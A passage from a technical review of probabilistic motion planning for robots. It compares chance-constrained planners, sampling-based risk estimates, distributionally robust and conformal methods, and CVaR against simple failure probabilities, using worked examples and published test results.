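The tree planners were about as fast as hybrid search on most missions, but their plans were much worse. For the large sweep, Strawser and Williams report a cost, based on time and energy, of 924 for hybrid search, 5,306 for CC-RRT-Connect and 50,750 for CC-RRT. The comparison favours hybrid search because it uses the tree planners' first plan without any smoothing. Hybrid search also had a ready-made manoeuvre for following the seafloor, while the tree planners sampled at random and discarded paths that strayed too far from it. Further sampling would probably narrow the gap, as Strawser and Williams acknowledge.

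Hybrid search gives up the proof that its plan is optimal. When the interleaved version finished, its plans were typically less than 20% better than hybrid search's. That is a small gain for the mission with three goals, where the interleaved version took 90 seconds and hybrid search took an eighth of a second, but someone planning a week-long survey might still want it.

### A robot arm has no flat walls

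The state of an arm with seven joints is a list of seven angles. A box on a table corresponds to a curved region in the seven-dimensional space of those angles, and no simple formula describes that region. The planner therefore has no flat sides to choose between and no h and g to put into the margin formula. A program can still test whether the arm would touch anything at a given set of angles.

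*Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (Dai, Hofmann and Williams, 2019) presents p-Chekov, a planner built around such tests. It first makes a plan as if there were no uncertainty. Before the robot starts work, a program builds a network called a *roadmap* by sampling 1,000 collision-free arm positions from the space of joint angles, linking each to its nearest neighbours where the way is clear, and storing the shortest route between every pair. When a request arrives, the planner looks up a stored route and passes it to a trajectory optimiser, which shortens and smooths it.

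They tested this part, leaving out risk, on a simulated Baxter robot in four settings, with 5,000 requests in each. The roadmap and optimiser together took between 0.59 and 1.08 seconds on average, while an ordinary RRT took 18 to 64 seconds. The optimiser alone, starting from a straight line between the start and goal, was about as fast as the combination but failed on 9% to 36% of requests. *Probabilistic motion planning and optimization incorporating chance constraints*, Dai's earlier thesis on the same planner, gives a failure rate below 1% for the combined method in typical applications. In the later tests, the rate depended on the setting. On a seven-level shelf full of boxes, the roadmap failed on 12% of requests, and about 2% of the optimised plans collided.

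p-Chekov then estimates the risk at each waypoint of the plan and compares it with that waypoint's share of the total bound. If some waypoints exceed their shares, the planner takes unused risk from the others, gives it to the offenders in proportion to their excess, adds a safety constraint at those points and optimises again. Iterative risk allocation needs a feasible plan to start from, whereas this procedure can start from a plan that breaks the bound.

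Estimating the collision risk is the bottleneck. Random sampling would need very many collision tests, so Dai and colleagues first used *quadrature*, which replaces each joint's bell curve with a few carefully chosen values. With two values per joint, one standard deviation on either side of the planned angle, seven joints give 2⁷ = 128 arm positions per waypoint, or 3,840 collision tests for a path of thirty waypoints. This is slow for planning on the spot, and the estimates are crude. The estimate at each waypoint can only be a multiple of 1/128, or 0.78%, but a 1% bound split equally over thirty waypoints allows only 0.033% at each. If an obstacle starts 1.5 standard deviations away along one joint, all 128 positions miss it and the estimate is zero, although the true risk is 6.7%.

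Their alternative was to learn the risk in advance. For each of two tabletop settings, they generated 60,000 examples, each with a random arm position, a random amount of uncertainty and the resulting risk, which they estimated from 100,000 random samples. This took six billion samples per setting, all drawn before the robot had to plan anything. Of the several kinds of regression model they fitted to the examples, neural networks predicted the risk best. Dai and colleagues report that p-Chekov planned significantly faster with the network than with quadrature.

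The network gives accurate estimates for the environment it was trained in. If someone moves the container on the table, the training examples no longer describe the scene, and the planner needs new ones. The chance constraint also depends on a regression model, whose errors can be largest where the examples were sparse. Testing each finished plan with fresh random samples would catch the worst of these errors but would use up some of the time saved.

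### Counting failures among samples

Sampling can also replace the whole calculation. A program draws N *samples*, each a complete set of errors for the trip, simulates the plan under each one, and counts the samples in which the robot collides. A single limit on this count replaces the 800 inequalities. Each sample counts at most once, however many times the robot collides in it, so this method avoids the double counting of Boole's inequality and doesn't need the 200 shares. The errors can have any distribution, and the obstacles can have any shape that a collision test can handle.

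Blackmore and colleagues' particle control, which took 481 seconds with twenty samples in the seabed test, does this inside a mixed-integer program. As Strawser and Williams point out, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for every sample, so adding samples to improve accuracy makes it larger. *Scenario optimisation* avoids these variables by requiring the plan to be safe in every sample, and there is an established theory for calculating how many samples are enough. According to Brudermüller and colleagues, however, that theory mostly covers convex and nearly convex problems, which do not include choosing a way around an obstacle, and it typically requires many more samples than tests show to be necessary.

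CC-VPSTO, the planner of Brudermüller and colleagues, permits some samples to fail, but fewer than the risk bound suggests. With 100 samples and a 5% bound, the obvious rule is to accept a plan if at most five samples collide. But a plan whose true risk is slightly above 5% would pass that test more than half the time. CC-VPSTO therefore looks for the largest number k such that a plan with a true risk of exactly δ would have k or fewer collisions with a probability of at most β:

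C(k; N, δ) ≤ β

Here C is the cumulative binomial distribution, the probability of at most k failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability δ. For N = 100, δ = 5% and β = 5%, the planner accepts at most k = 1 colliding sample instead of five, because the probability of at most one collision is 3.7%, which is below β, and that of at most two is 11.8%, which is above it.

Strictly, this reasoning applies only to a plan chosen without looking at the samples. An optimiser compares many plans on the same samples and favours those that happen to avoid them. Brudermüller and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic unless the finished plan passes a second test on fresh samples. Repeating the test until some plan passes weakens the guarantee again, because each attempt is another chance for a bad plan to pass.

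The planner describes a path by a few intermediate points and draws many candidate sets from a bell curve. It scores each candidate, adding a very large penalty if more than k samples collide, then moves the curve towards the best candidates and repeats. This method does not need gradients, which a count of collisions does not provide. The current version cannot plan for robots with restricted steering, such as those with two driven wheels.

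In one experiment, a real robot arm had to reach across a conveyor belt while a box on it reversed direction at random. Using 100 samples and looking three seconds ahead, the planner replanned three times per second on a desktop processor without a graphics card. In simulations with four or five moving obstacles, Brudermüller and colleagues compared the corrected count with the uncorrected count and with a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Only the corrected count kept successes high and collisions low when there were few samples.

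Strawser and Williams combined sampling with a gradient-based optimiser. They replaced the yes-or-no result of each simulation with a smooth function of how far the vehicle's body overlaps the obstacle, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. For a simulated car steering around a single obstacle, the optimiser took 28 seconds with 100 samples from a cold start. When it started from an earlier solution, it took 6.4 seconds with 137 samples and 182 seconds with 3,732. Using a graphics card cut the time for 3,732 samples to 24 seconds.

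### Is it the constraints that make planning slow?

A robot that knew its position perfectly would still face the 800 inequalities and the 4²⁰⁰ combinations, but without the margins. In the tests on the Baxter arm, the ordinary RRT needed up to a minute per plan even with no uncertainty in the problem. Much of the time that people attribute to chance constraints is spent finding a way around obstacles.

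The complaint still holds in 2026 for mixed-integer programs that cover every obstacle at every step. Processors have improved since Strawser and Williams ran their comparison, but each additional obstacle in the room adds twenty choices with four options each. If a solver had to check every combination, a machine a thousand times faster could handle only five more choices in the same time. Branch and bound usually does far better than that, and the proof of optimality may justify the wait when there are only a few obstacles or the plan is made hours ahead.

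For a vehicle with simple dynamics and Gaussian errors, the complaint was already out of date in 2022. Hybrid search found its first plan in about half a second or less on all five glider missions around a real underwater volcano. The answer is less clear for robot arms, because planning without considering risk takes about a second and every round of risk estimation and repair adds to that. p-Chekov is therefore better suited to a robot that can pause before it moves than to one that must dodge a moving hand.

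When a planner estimates risk from samples, its planning time depends mainly on how small the risk bound is. The April 2026 version of CC-VPSTO, by Brudermüller and colleagues, still runs at three plans per second with 100 samples. At 95% confidence, 100 samples cannot support a bound below about 3%, even if none of them collides. A 1% bound needs at least 299 samples. Simulating the samples takes most of the planning time, so that time plausibly grows in proportion to their number, which would mean one plan per second on the same processor. At that rate, the 0.0001% bound that Ono, Williams and Blackmore set for their passenger aircraft would need about three million samples and nearly three hours per plan. Graphics cards would shorten this, and so would *importance sampling*, which draws rare, dangerous errors more often and then corrects the risk estimate to account for this.

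## Does the promised bound hold when the robot moves?

The 1% bound on the robot's trip across the room rests on assumptions that real robots violate. It assumes that position errors follow a bell curve of the stated width, that the equations of motion are correct, that no collision happens between time steps, and that the robot makes a single plan and follows it to the end. Each of these problems has a fix, but every fix requires extra clearance, data or computing time, and some only replace one assumption with another.

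### Errors that are not Gaussian

Suppose the robot's wheels slip 2% of the time. Its position error has a standard deviation of 1.23 m when they slip and 0.1 m when they don't. The overall standard deviation is still 0.2 m, so someone who measured only that would choose the same margins as before. For a 1% bound at a single wall, the 0.465 m margin still works, because the true risk is 0.7%. But when the planner divides the 1% among twenty steps, it uses a 0.658 m margin to hold the risk at each step to 0.05%, and the true risk is 0.59%, twelve times as high. Splitting a moderate bound for the trip gives each step a strict bound, which depends on the far tail of the distribution, where measurements are scarce.

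*Cantelli's inequality* removes the need to know the shape of the distribution. For any error with mean zero and standard deviation σ,

Pr( error ≥ r ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + r²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for r gives a margin of σ√((1 − δ)/δ). At δ = 1% this is √99 = 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.33, so the margin grows from 0.465 m to 1.99 m. Splitting the 1% equally into twenty shares raises it to 44.7 standard deviations, or 8.9 m, which is more than the room's 6 m width.

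The margin is so large because the inequality has to hold for some very odd distributions. In the worst one, the robot is 1.99 m closer to the wall than planned 1% of the time and 2 cm further away the rest of the time. No real robot behaves like this, but we can't rule it out from the mean and variance alone.

Planners that work from the mean, the variance and sometimes higher moments are called *moment-based*. *Non-Gaussian Risk Bounded Trajectory Optimization for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Han, Jasour and Williams, 2022) reduces the margin by assuming that the distribution has a single peak. For margins above about 1.3 standard deviations, this multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9. A 1% risk then needs 6.59 standard deviations, or 1.32 m in the room. The planner also handles curved obstacles and steering. It describes each obstacle by a polynomial that is negative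 inside the obstacle, then bounds the risk using the mean of the polynomial and the mean of its square. The inequality requires the distribution of the polynomial's value to have a single peak, which a single-peaked position error does not ensure, although the paper presents the method as suitable for arbitrary uncertainties.

### Guarding against every distribution near the data

A *distributionally robust* constraint requires the risk to stay below δ for every distribution in a stated set. Recent planners often use the set of all distributions within some *Wasserstein distance* ε of a reference, such as the distribution of recorded errors. If two distributions are pictured as heaps of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other.

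A program can easily find the worst distribution in this set. It sorts the recorded errors by how close each would bring the robot to an obstacle, then moves the closest ones into the obstacle until the distance moved, averaged over all the errors, reaches ε. The fraction that ends up inside is the worst-case risk. Suppose the closest 1% of the errors would leave the robot 30 cm from the obstacle on average. Moving them all into it takes an average of 0.01 × 30 cm = 3 mm over the full set, so a radius of 3 mm is enough for the worst-case risk to reach a 1% bound.

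The radius therefore has to be tiny, which takes a great deal of data. Gracia and colleagues derive a radius that contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. One of its two terms is φ√(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where φ is the widest possible spread of the errors, N the number of samples and β the permitted chance that the radius is too small. Suppose an error in the room can never exceed 0.8 m, so φ = 1.6 m, and let β = 0.1%. If the samples look Gaussian, this term alone leads to the following margins for a 1% risk at one wall:

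| Samples | Radius | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 cm | 3.5 m |
| 1 million | 3 mm | 0.83 m |
| 100 million | 0.3 mm | 0.54 m |

With a million samples or fewer, the user would do better to ignore the probabilities and stay 0.8 m from the wall, which rules out a collision. The probabilistic approach compares better over many steps, because the hard limits on the disturbances add up in full while the disturbances themselves partly cancel out.

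Gracia and colleagues used 100 million samples in their simulations. A real robot making one run a minute would take 190 years to collect that many. Their method already limits the number of samples it needs by learning only the distribution of the quantities that the obstacles restrict, such as the two position coordinates of a drone with an eight-dimensional state. The planner can also reuse the result on any map, as long as the robot and its disturbances stay the same.

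The planner finds paths that moment-based methods miss. In scenes with ten random obstacles and non-Gaussian noise, it found a path within five minutes in 76% of runs, compared with 3% and 9% for two earlier planners that use only the mean and covariance. With Gaussian noise, the figures were 81%, 13% and 25%. Its successful searches took about 15 seconds on average, while theirs took less than two. In more open scenes, the earlier planners also nearly always succeeded.

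*U-OBCA* needs far less data because it centres the set on a Gaussian and requires only the mean and covariance of the errors. Its simulations use a radius of 0.001 standard deviations. In the room, that radius raises the margin at 1% from 0.465 m to 0.527 m.

That extra 6 cm gives little protection. The distribution for the robot with slipping wheels is at least 0.3 standard deviations from a Gaussian, which is 300 times the radius, and a radius that large would require a margin of about 6.5 m. A large enough radius will always satisfy *U-OBCA*'s assumption, but there may be no feasible plan with the margin it requires. Gracia and colleagues say that other sampling-based planners of this kind also tune the radius instead of calculating it.

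### A wrong model of the robot

Some errors are systematic. If the robot is 5% slower than its model predicts, it will be half a metre behind its predicted position after a planned 10 m on every trip. A planner that treats this error as random noise around a correct prediction will put its safety margin around the wrong position.

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin from past prediction errors, without a model of their cause. Suppose a robot runs 99 times, and the largest gap between its predicted and actual path is recorded for each run. If the next run is of the same kind, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds all 99 recorded gaps is 1%. The largest recorded gap is therefore the margin for a 1% risk. With only 98 runs, the method can't give a finite margin for that risk. For a 10% risk, the margin is the 90th smallest of the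 99 gaps.

This 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that someone might have recorded. Any particular set may, by chance, contain no large errors. If the gaps vary continuously, the margin from a single set has a 37% chance of a true risk above 1%, and a 5% chance of a true risk above 3%.

Natraj and colleagues apply the idea to whole planning problems. They draw random maps, plan on each with the inaccurate model, run the plans on the true system and record the largest deviation from the plan in each run. The planner then enlarges every obstacle, and shrinks the goal, by the resulting margin. The new problem contains no probabilities, so any planner can solve it. But the same margin applies from the first step, before any error has built up.

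The simulations used a car that moved 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted, and a quadrotor whose neural network model was trained without the random disturbances it later met. Each version had 1,000 calibration runs on the true system, with ten plans on each of 100 maps. Target success levels ranged from 30% to 90%. At the 90% level, every plan returned for the quadrotor succeeded, compared with about 55% on the same maps when the planner ignored the model error. At higher levels, the planner found plans for fewer maps.

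This test differs from the theory in two ways. The proof uses the largest deviation over every plan that the inaccurate model considers feasible, while the experiments sampled ten such plans. The guarantee also averages over all maps, but the success rate counts only maps for which the planner returned a plan. If the planner returned plans for half the maps, a 10% failure rate over all maps could mean 20% among the maps with plans.

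The ranking argument requires the old and new runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the runs is equally probable. Natraj and colleagues assume that all the maps are independent draws from one distribution, which is sufficient. Calibrating on a dry floor and then driving on a wet one breaks the assumption, as does moving the robot to a building with longer routes.

The planner in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) recalibrates while the robot moves by comparing each prediction of an obstacle's motion with how the obstacle then moves. It enlarges the predicted radius if too many obstacles fall outside it and shrinks the radius if too few do. This suits a crowd whose behaviour changes gradually, but the correction comes only after the predictions have started to fail.

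### Between two safe waypoints

Most of these constraints apply only at the time steps. A robot that moves one metre per step could be 0.5 m in front of a thin partition at one step and 0.5 m behind it at the next, with an acceptable risk at both.

Near a corner, the risk can also be higher between waypoints than at them. Suppose two consecutive waypoints near the corner of a cabinet are each 0.465 m clear of a different side. If they are half a metre apart, the risk midway between them is about 0.6%, twice the risk at either waypoint but still below 1%. If they are a metre apart, the risk midway is 8%.

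Shorter time steps help, but they divide the risk bound among more steps. The planner can also require both ends of each segment to clear the same side of the obstacle, so that the straight line between them clears it too. At each corner, the robot then needs a waypoint that clears both adjacent sides, which makes the path slightly longer.

It is also possible to prove that a condition holds throughout an interval. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* does this for a robot arm near obstacles of uncertain size and position. Cantelli's inequality turns the risk bound into a polynomial in position and time that must not be negative. A solver then tries to write that polynomial as

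s₀ + s₁ · (t − t₀)(t₁ − t) + s₂ · (1 − pᵀQp)

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are sums of squares and so never negative. The factor after s₁ is not negative between times t₀ and t₁. The factor after s₂ is not negative inside an ellipsoid drawn around one link of the arm, where p is a position relative to its centre and the matrix Q sets its shape. If the solver succeeds, the bound holds at every moment of the interval and at every point of the ellipsoid.

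Checking fifteen steps with six ellipsoids took about 3.8 seconds on several processors, too slow for an arm that replans six times a second. The planner therefore uses fast physics simulation to compare candidate motions and applies the proof only to the next step of the chosen motion. It also treats the arm as stationary during each short step, so the proof doesn't cover the arm's movement between positions.

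### A new bound with every plan

A robot that replans gets a new risk bound each time. If it carries out 100 plans on a journey, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The figure is lower if the robot executes only the first of twenty steps before it replans. If the risk is spread evenly over the steps, each plan contributes 0.05%, and 100 plans contribute about 5%. But a planner that reallocates risk can assign almost the whole 1% to the next step in a narrow gap, replan, and do the same again.

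A user who can limit the number of plans in advance can instead set one risk bound for the whole journey and divide it among the plans. If the bound is 1% and there are 100 plans, each plan gets 0.01%, which raises the margin at a single wall from 0.465 m to 0.744 m.

Suganda and Hu use risk to decide when to replan. A safety filter corrects the next command if it is dangerous, while a monitor checks the rest of the current plan. For each obstacle and future step, the monitor estimates the average violation of the safety margin over a worst fraction of outcomes and divides it by a chosen depth, η. By *Markov's inequality*, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds η is at most its average divided by η. For example, if the average violation is 1 mm, the probability of a violation deeper than 10 cm is at most 1%. The monitor adds up these limits, and if the total exceeds a budget,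 the planner tries a different speed or route around the obstacles.

The total bounds the risk of one fixed plan, given what the robot knows at that moment. Suganda and Hu state that this bound is not guaranteed to hold as the robot moves and replans. When no alternative meets the budget, the planner takes the least risky one, so even a single plan may exceed the budget. The method times replanning better, but the risks of successive plans can still add up without limit.

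### Promised and observed failure rates

All the results in this table come from simulation.

| Test | Promised limit on risk | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gracia and colleagues, four-dimensional system | 1% at each step | 0–1% of runs |
| *U-OBCA*, parking | 1% per step and obstacle | 2.9% of 1,000 runs |
| *U-OBCA*, parking | 10% per step and obstacle | 13% of 1,000 runs |
| Natraj and colleagues, quadrotor | 10% per task, averaged over tasks | none among the returned plans |
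| Suganda and Hu, crowd of 30 obstacles | a budget for each plan, none for the trip | 3% of 100 runs |

Gracia and colleagues give their threshold as a safety probability of 0.01, which makes sense only if they mean a 1% risk.

The parking results do not contradict *U-OBCA*'s per-step bound, but they show how loosely such a bound can limit the risk of a whole manoeuvre. With 100 steps and five obstacles, the plan has 500 limits of 1%, which would allow a collision on 99% of trips if the failures were independent. The observed rate is far lower because the car is close to an obstacle at only a few steps, but it is still about three times the 1% that a user might take to be the risk of the whole manoeuvre. There were 32 collisions over all steps and runs of the simulation, and if most of them happened at the same step, that step exceeded its 1% limit. A planner that ignored the uncertainty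 collided on 98.6% of runs. With the 1% limit, the car waits for a moving obstacle to pass before it enters the space, while with a 10% limit it goes first.

As with a planner's samples, 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% bound. Suganda and Hu's hardware test had ten runs, with virtual obstacles. Their crowd simulation also doesn't show a clear difference in collision rate between the full method and its safety filter alone, which had a 4% collision rate.

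Most of these simulations also drew their errors from the distribution that the planner had been given or had learned from, so they test the calculations much more than the assumptions. *U-OBCA*'s parking test, for example, used Gaussian noise, so it gives no evidence about the other distributions that the method is meant to cover. Suganda and Hu, however, changed the noise during a run from Gaussian to a heavier-tailed distribution. In that test, their full method had 83% fewer collisions than the safety filter alone and 78% fewer than simpler rules for when to replan.

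## What do people choose by hand, and what do those choices decide?

Even if a 1% bound holds exactly, it does not determine which path the robot takes. Suppose the robot in the room has two ways across. Path A takes 60 s with a 0.9% risk of collision, and path B takes 78 s with a 0.01% risk. Both meet the bound. A planner that minimises time chooses A, which is 18 seconds faster but has ninety times the risk.

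The risk bound only determines which plans are acceptable, and the cost function ranks those plans. If the cost includes only time, lowering a plan's risk from 0.9% to 0.01% does not improve its rank. Tightening the bound from 5% to 1% makes no difference here, but tightening it to 0.5% excludes A. If the bound is below 0.01%, no plan is feasible.

The planner could also switch to B if its cost function included risk. If a collision counts as V seconds, the totals are 60 + 0.009V for A and 78 + 0.0001V for B, so B has the lower total once V exceeds 18/0.0089, or about 2,020 s (34 minutes). Most people would put a collision with a child far above that and a bump against a cardboard box well below it, but a single 1% bound on collisions applies equally to both.

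### What counts as failure, and how much of it to allow

People have to define failure before they can limit its probability. For a simulated Mars landing, Ono, Pavone and colleagues used images from an orbiting camera to mark ground as unsafe where it was steep or had obstacles such as rocks. A person still has to choose the slope above which ground counts as unsafe.

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) simulates a robot arm that pushes a box into a partly filled bookcase. A motion is unsafe if the box comes within 2 mm of the bookcase or its contents, or if the contact force or the load on the grip exceeds 80 N. The box counts as stowed if it ends up roughly the right way round and within 60 mm of its target, a tolerance almost as large as the box's 62.5 mm width. Changing any of these numbers could change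 the reported failure rate even if the arm moved exactly as before.

The user usually chooses the risk bound δ as well. Mission staff accepted landing risks corresponding to a δ of 9% for Spirit and 4% for Opportunity, two nearly identical rovers bound for different sites. In the research described so far, δ ranges from 0.0001% to 20%. Round numbers like these are good enough for comparing algorithms, but they don't show how much risk a hospital should accept from a delivery robot.

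### The price of risk

One way to choose δ is to try several values and see what each one costs. The penalty that Ono, Pavone and colleagues' planner adjusts to meet the bound makes this easy. It is the λ in the sum that the planner minimises:

expected cost + λ × risk

This λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. It is the penalty the planner assigns to a failure, in the same units as the cost. Loosening δ by a small amount ε lowers the best achievable cost by about λε, provided that cost varies smoothly with the bound.

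In the two-path example, the fastest path already meets a 1% bound, so the risk penalty is zero and the planner adds no time to make the trip safer. Under a 0.5% bound, the penalty must exceed 2,020 s before the planner chooses B.

For the Mars landing, the cost was the distance the rover would then have to drive to visit a set number of scientific targets. The nine targets were in a real landscape 2 km square. The lander could correct its course in three stages, by up to 3 km, 20 m and 6 m, and each correction had a random error.

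| Risk bound | Price of a failed landing | Risk of the plan | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 m | 0.990% | 638 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 m | 0.016% | 645 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 m | 0.0094% | 646 m |

Under the 1% bound, the lander aims near one target. Under the 0.1% bound, it aims near another, where the drive is longer but there are fewer obstacles. No penalty on risk gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, because at a penalty of about 800 m the best landing spot jumps from one target to the other and the risk falls from above 0.1% to 0.016%. The planner therefore uses only a sixth of the risk that the 0.1% bound allows.

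The equivalent driving distances are easier to judge than the percentages. The 1% bound implies that losing a rover is no worse than driving an extra 725 m, which no mission team would accept. Making the bound a hundred times stricter adds only about 8 m to the drive. A team that saw this table would choose 0.01%, and would probably ask how much distance an even stricter bound would add.

Stricter bounds also added little to path length in their path-planning test, which used 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles. Reducing the bound from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the average path from 82.6 to 87.2 units, or by less than 6%. In a cluttered room with only one short way through, the same reduction could lengthen the path far more, so a user has to repeat the comparison for each kind of task.

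### Terms and weights in the cost

The path-planning test also shows how much can depend on a weight. The penalty was 1 for missing the goal and 0.00001 for each unit of path length. Ono, Pavone and colleagues explain that the path-length penalty must be very small, or the optimal plan is to stay at the start. Changing the risk bound would not fix this, because the bound does not favor plans that leave the start.

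People also decide which quantities to limit and which to include in the cost function. In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% risk bound, Ono, Pavone and colleagues limited the travel time from Earth and again minimised the expected drive after landing. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 days shortened that drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m, because some of the slower trajectories let the spacecraft descend more steeply and land more precisely. The planner could add up to 90 days of travel to save 28 m of driving because travel time within the limit was not penalised. A chance constraint likewise does not penalise risk below its bound.

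Putting everything in the cost avoids this, but then someone has to choose a weight for each term. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) warn in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that adjusting a cost until the robot seems careful enough can become "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour.

### One per cent of what?

A probability of failure also leaves out how bad the failure would be. Suppose two plans take equally long and each has a 1% chance of failure, but failure would cause 100 times as much harm in one as in the other. Both meet a 1% chance constraint, so a planner that minimises time ranks them equally.

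Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, does distinguish the two plans. Over the worst 1%, it is 1 for the first plan and 100 for the second. These values depend on the chosen fraction. Over the worst 5%, they drop to 0.2 and 20, and over all outcomes CVaR equals the expected harm, 0.01 and 1.

Majumdar and Pavone argue for CVaR and related measures by asking what any sensible measure of risk must do. They imagine a certification agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might cause. The size of the deposit is the measured risk. All costs have to be in money, and the deposit should follow six rules, or *axioms*:

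- *Monotonicity*: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain cost of €100 adds €100 to the deposit.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every possible cost doubles the deposit.
- *Subadditivity*: two robots together never need a larger deposit than the sum of their separate deposits.
- *Comonotone additivity*: if the costs of the two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
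- *Law invariance*: the deposit depends only on how probable each cost is, not on which event causes it.

CVaR satisfies all six, as do the expected cost and the worst case. Many robot planners instead use the mean plus a multiple of the variance, which satisfies only the last of the six. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally probable outcomes, in which one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second. A robot using this measure would choose the second controller because its costs vary less.

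The measure closest to a chance constraint is *value at risk* (VaR), the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with a probability of at most δ. Limiting VaR to zero is the same as requiring the probability of a positive cost to be at most δ. VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. For example, suppose two independent robots each have a 0.9% chance of causing €100 of damage. At δ = 1%, each robot's VaR is zero, but together they have about a 1.8% chance of causing damage, so their combined VaR is €100. Individual chance constraints have the same weakness.

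Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example of VaR ignoring severity. One option costs 1 or 2 with a probability of 40% each, and 3 with a probability of 20%. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At δ = 30%, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the option with a 20% chance of costing ten billion. Chance-constrained planners usually use the probability of violating a constraint to exclude plans, then rank the rest by expected cost instead of VaR. If that cost included the ten billion, the second option would rank far below the first. The danger is greatest when the cost includes only time or distance, and not damage.

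The axioms are also open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by saying that multiplying every cost by the same factor only changes the units. But costs can also double because the damage doubles, and an owner who could pay for one wrecked car might go bankrupt after two. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that the axioms about combining risks make less sense for low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright and its gaze on a target at the same time.

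The six axioms also allow more than one measure. Each is a weighted average of CVaRs over different fractions, so someone still has to choose the weights. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning this choice from people.

CVaR has a further problem when a robot makes decisions one after another. Majumdar and Pavone show that a plan can exceed a CVaR limit at the start yet be within it in every state the robot could reach one step later. Applying CVaR one step at a time, and including the assessed risk of later steps in each calculation, removes the inconsistency, but the result is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the whole trip.

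### A number that people can check

The best argument for keeping a probability is that people can state and check it easily. Majumdar and Pavone themselves say that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. An inspector can count collisions without deciding how bad each one was, and enough runs without a collision will support the bound on their probability. Collision-free runs can't bound CVaR, however many there are, unless the inspector knows the worst possible harm, because a failure that hasn't happened could be arbitrarily bad.

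Supporters of CVaR have two good replies. First, Enwerem and colleagues prove that if the CVaR of the safety violation over the worst 1% of outcomes is at most zero, the plan is safe with a probability of at least 99%. A plan that meets this CVaR limit therefore also satisfies a chance constraint, and the inspector can still count failures. Second, regulators have used CVaR in practice. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. But banks already record their losses in money, while a robot's developer would first have to put a price on harms such as a broken arm.

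Whether CVaR changes the plan depends on the error distribution. Let the loss at a wall be the robot's signed distance past it. If the errors are Gaussian, keeping CVaR over the worst 1% at or below zero requires a margin of 2.67 standard deviations. In the room, that is 0.53 m, compared with 0.465 m for a 1% chance constraint. A chance constraint with δ = 0.38% gives the same 0.53 m margin, so at a single wall the user could choose a smaller δ instead of using CVaR.

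By contrast, if the planner knows the true distribution of errors for the robot with slipping wheels, a 1% chance constraint requires a margin of only 0.29 m, while the CVaR limit requires 1.01 m. The CVaR margin is larger because CVaR accounts for how far the robot goes when its wheels slip, which the chance constraint ignores. However, the distance past a wall is a poor measure of damage, since a real wall would stop the robot and the robot's speed would matter more.

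### CVaR in two recent planners

Enwerem and colleagues tested a CVaR limit on the bookcase task. The slot leaves 8.75 mm of clearance on each side of the box, but the initial error in the estimate of its position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. With the limit on the worst 5% of outcomes, the arm stowed the box in 82% of trials, compared with 73% for the worst 10% and 55% for the worst half. The arm never touched the outside of the bookcase with the first two settings, but did in 27% of trials with the third. A planner described as chance-constrained succeeded in 50% of trials.

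This is weak evidence that CVaR works better than a probability. The chance-constrained planner used a single best estimate of the slot's position, so its constraint did not contain a probability. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of CVaR. Each setting had only 11 trials, so 82% and 55% are nine and six successes, and 50% is not a possible result.

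The number of samples also affects what the CVaR limit requires. The controller considers 16 possible slots at a time, and the worst 5% of 16 rounds up to one. In the most successful setting, the limit therefore only requires the worst sample to be safe, as would a rule that counts failures and allows none. The controller can still violate this requirement, because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

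Their safety margin is the smallest of three numbers, one a distance and the other two forces, with no scaling factors. This is harmless for a chance constraint, because only the sign of the margin matters. But CVaR averages the sizes of the violations, so measuring the distance in millimetres instead of metres can change its value.

*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka, 2026) puts CVaR in the cost instead of a constraint. Its planner for a wheeled rover first grows a tree to find a route, then smooths the route by minimising a weighted sum that includes control effort, risk and path length. When the first stage ignored risk, the rover went straight between two high-risk areas, with a reported joint collision risk of 0.94. Smoothing reduced this to 0.29 but could not move the path to the other side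 of an obstacle. When the first stage included risk, the rover took a different route and the final collision risk was 0.006. The control cost was about the same, 18.4 compared with 18.6.

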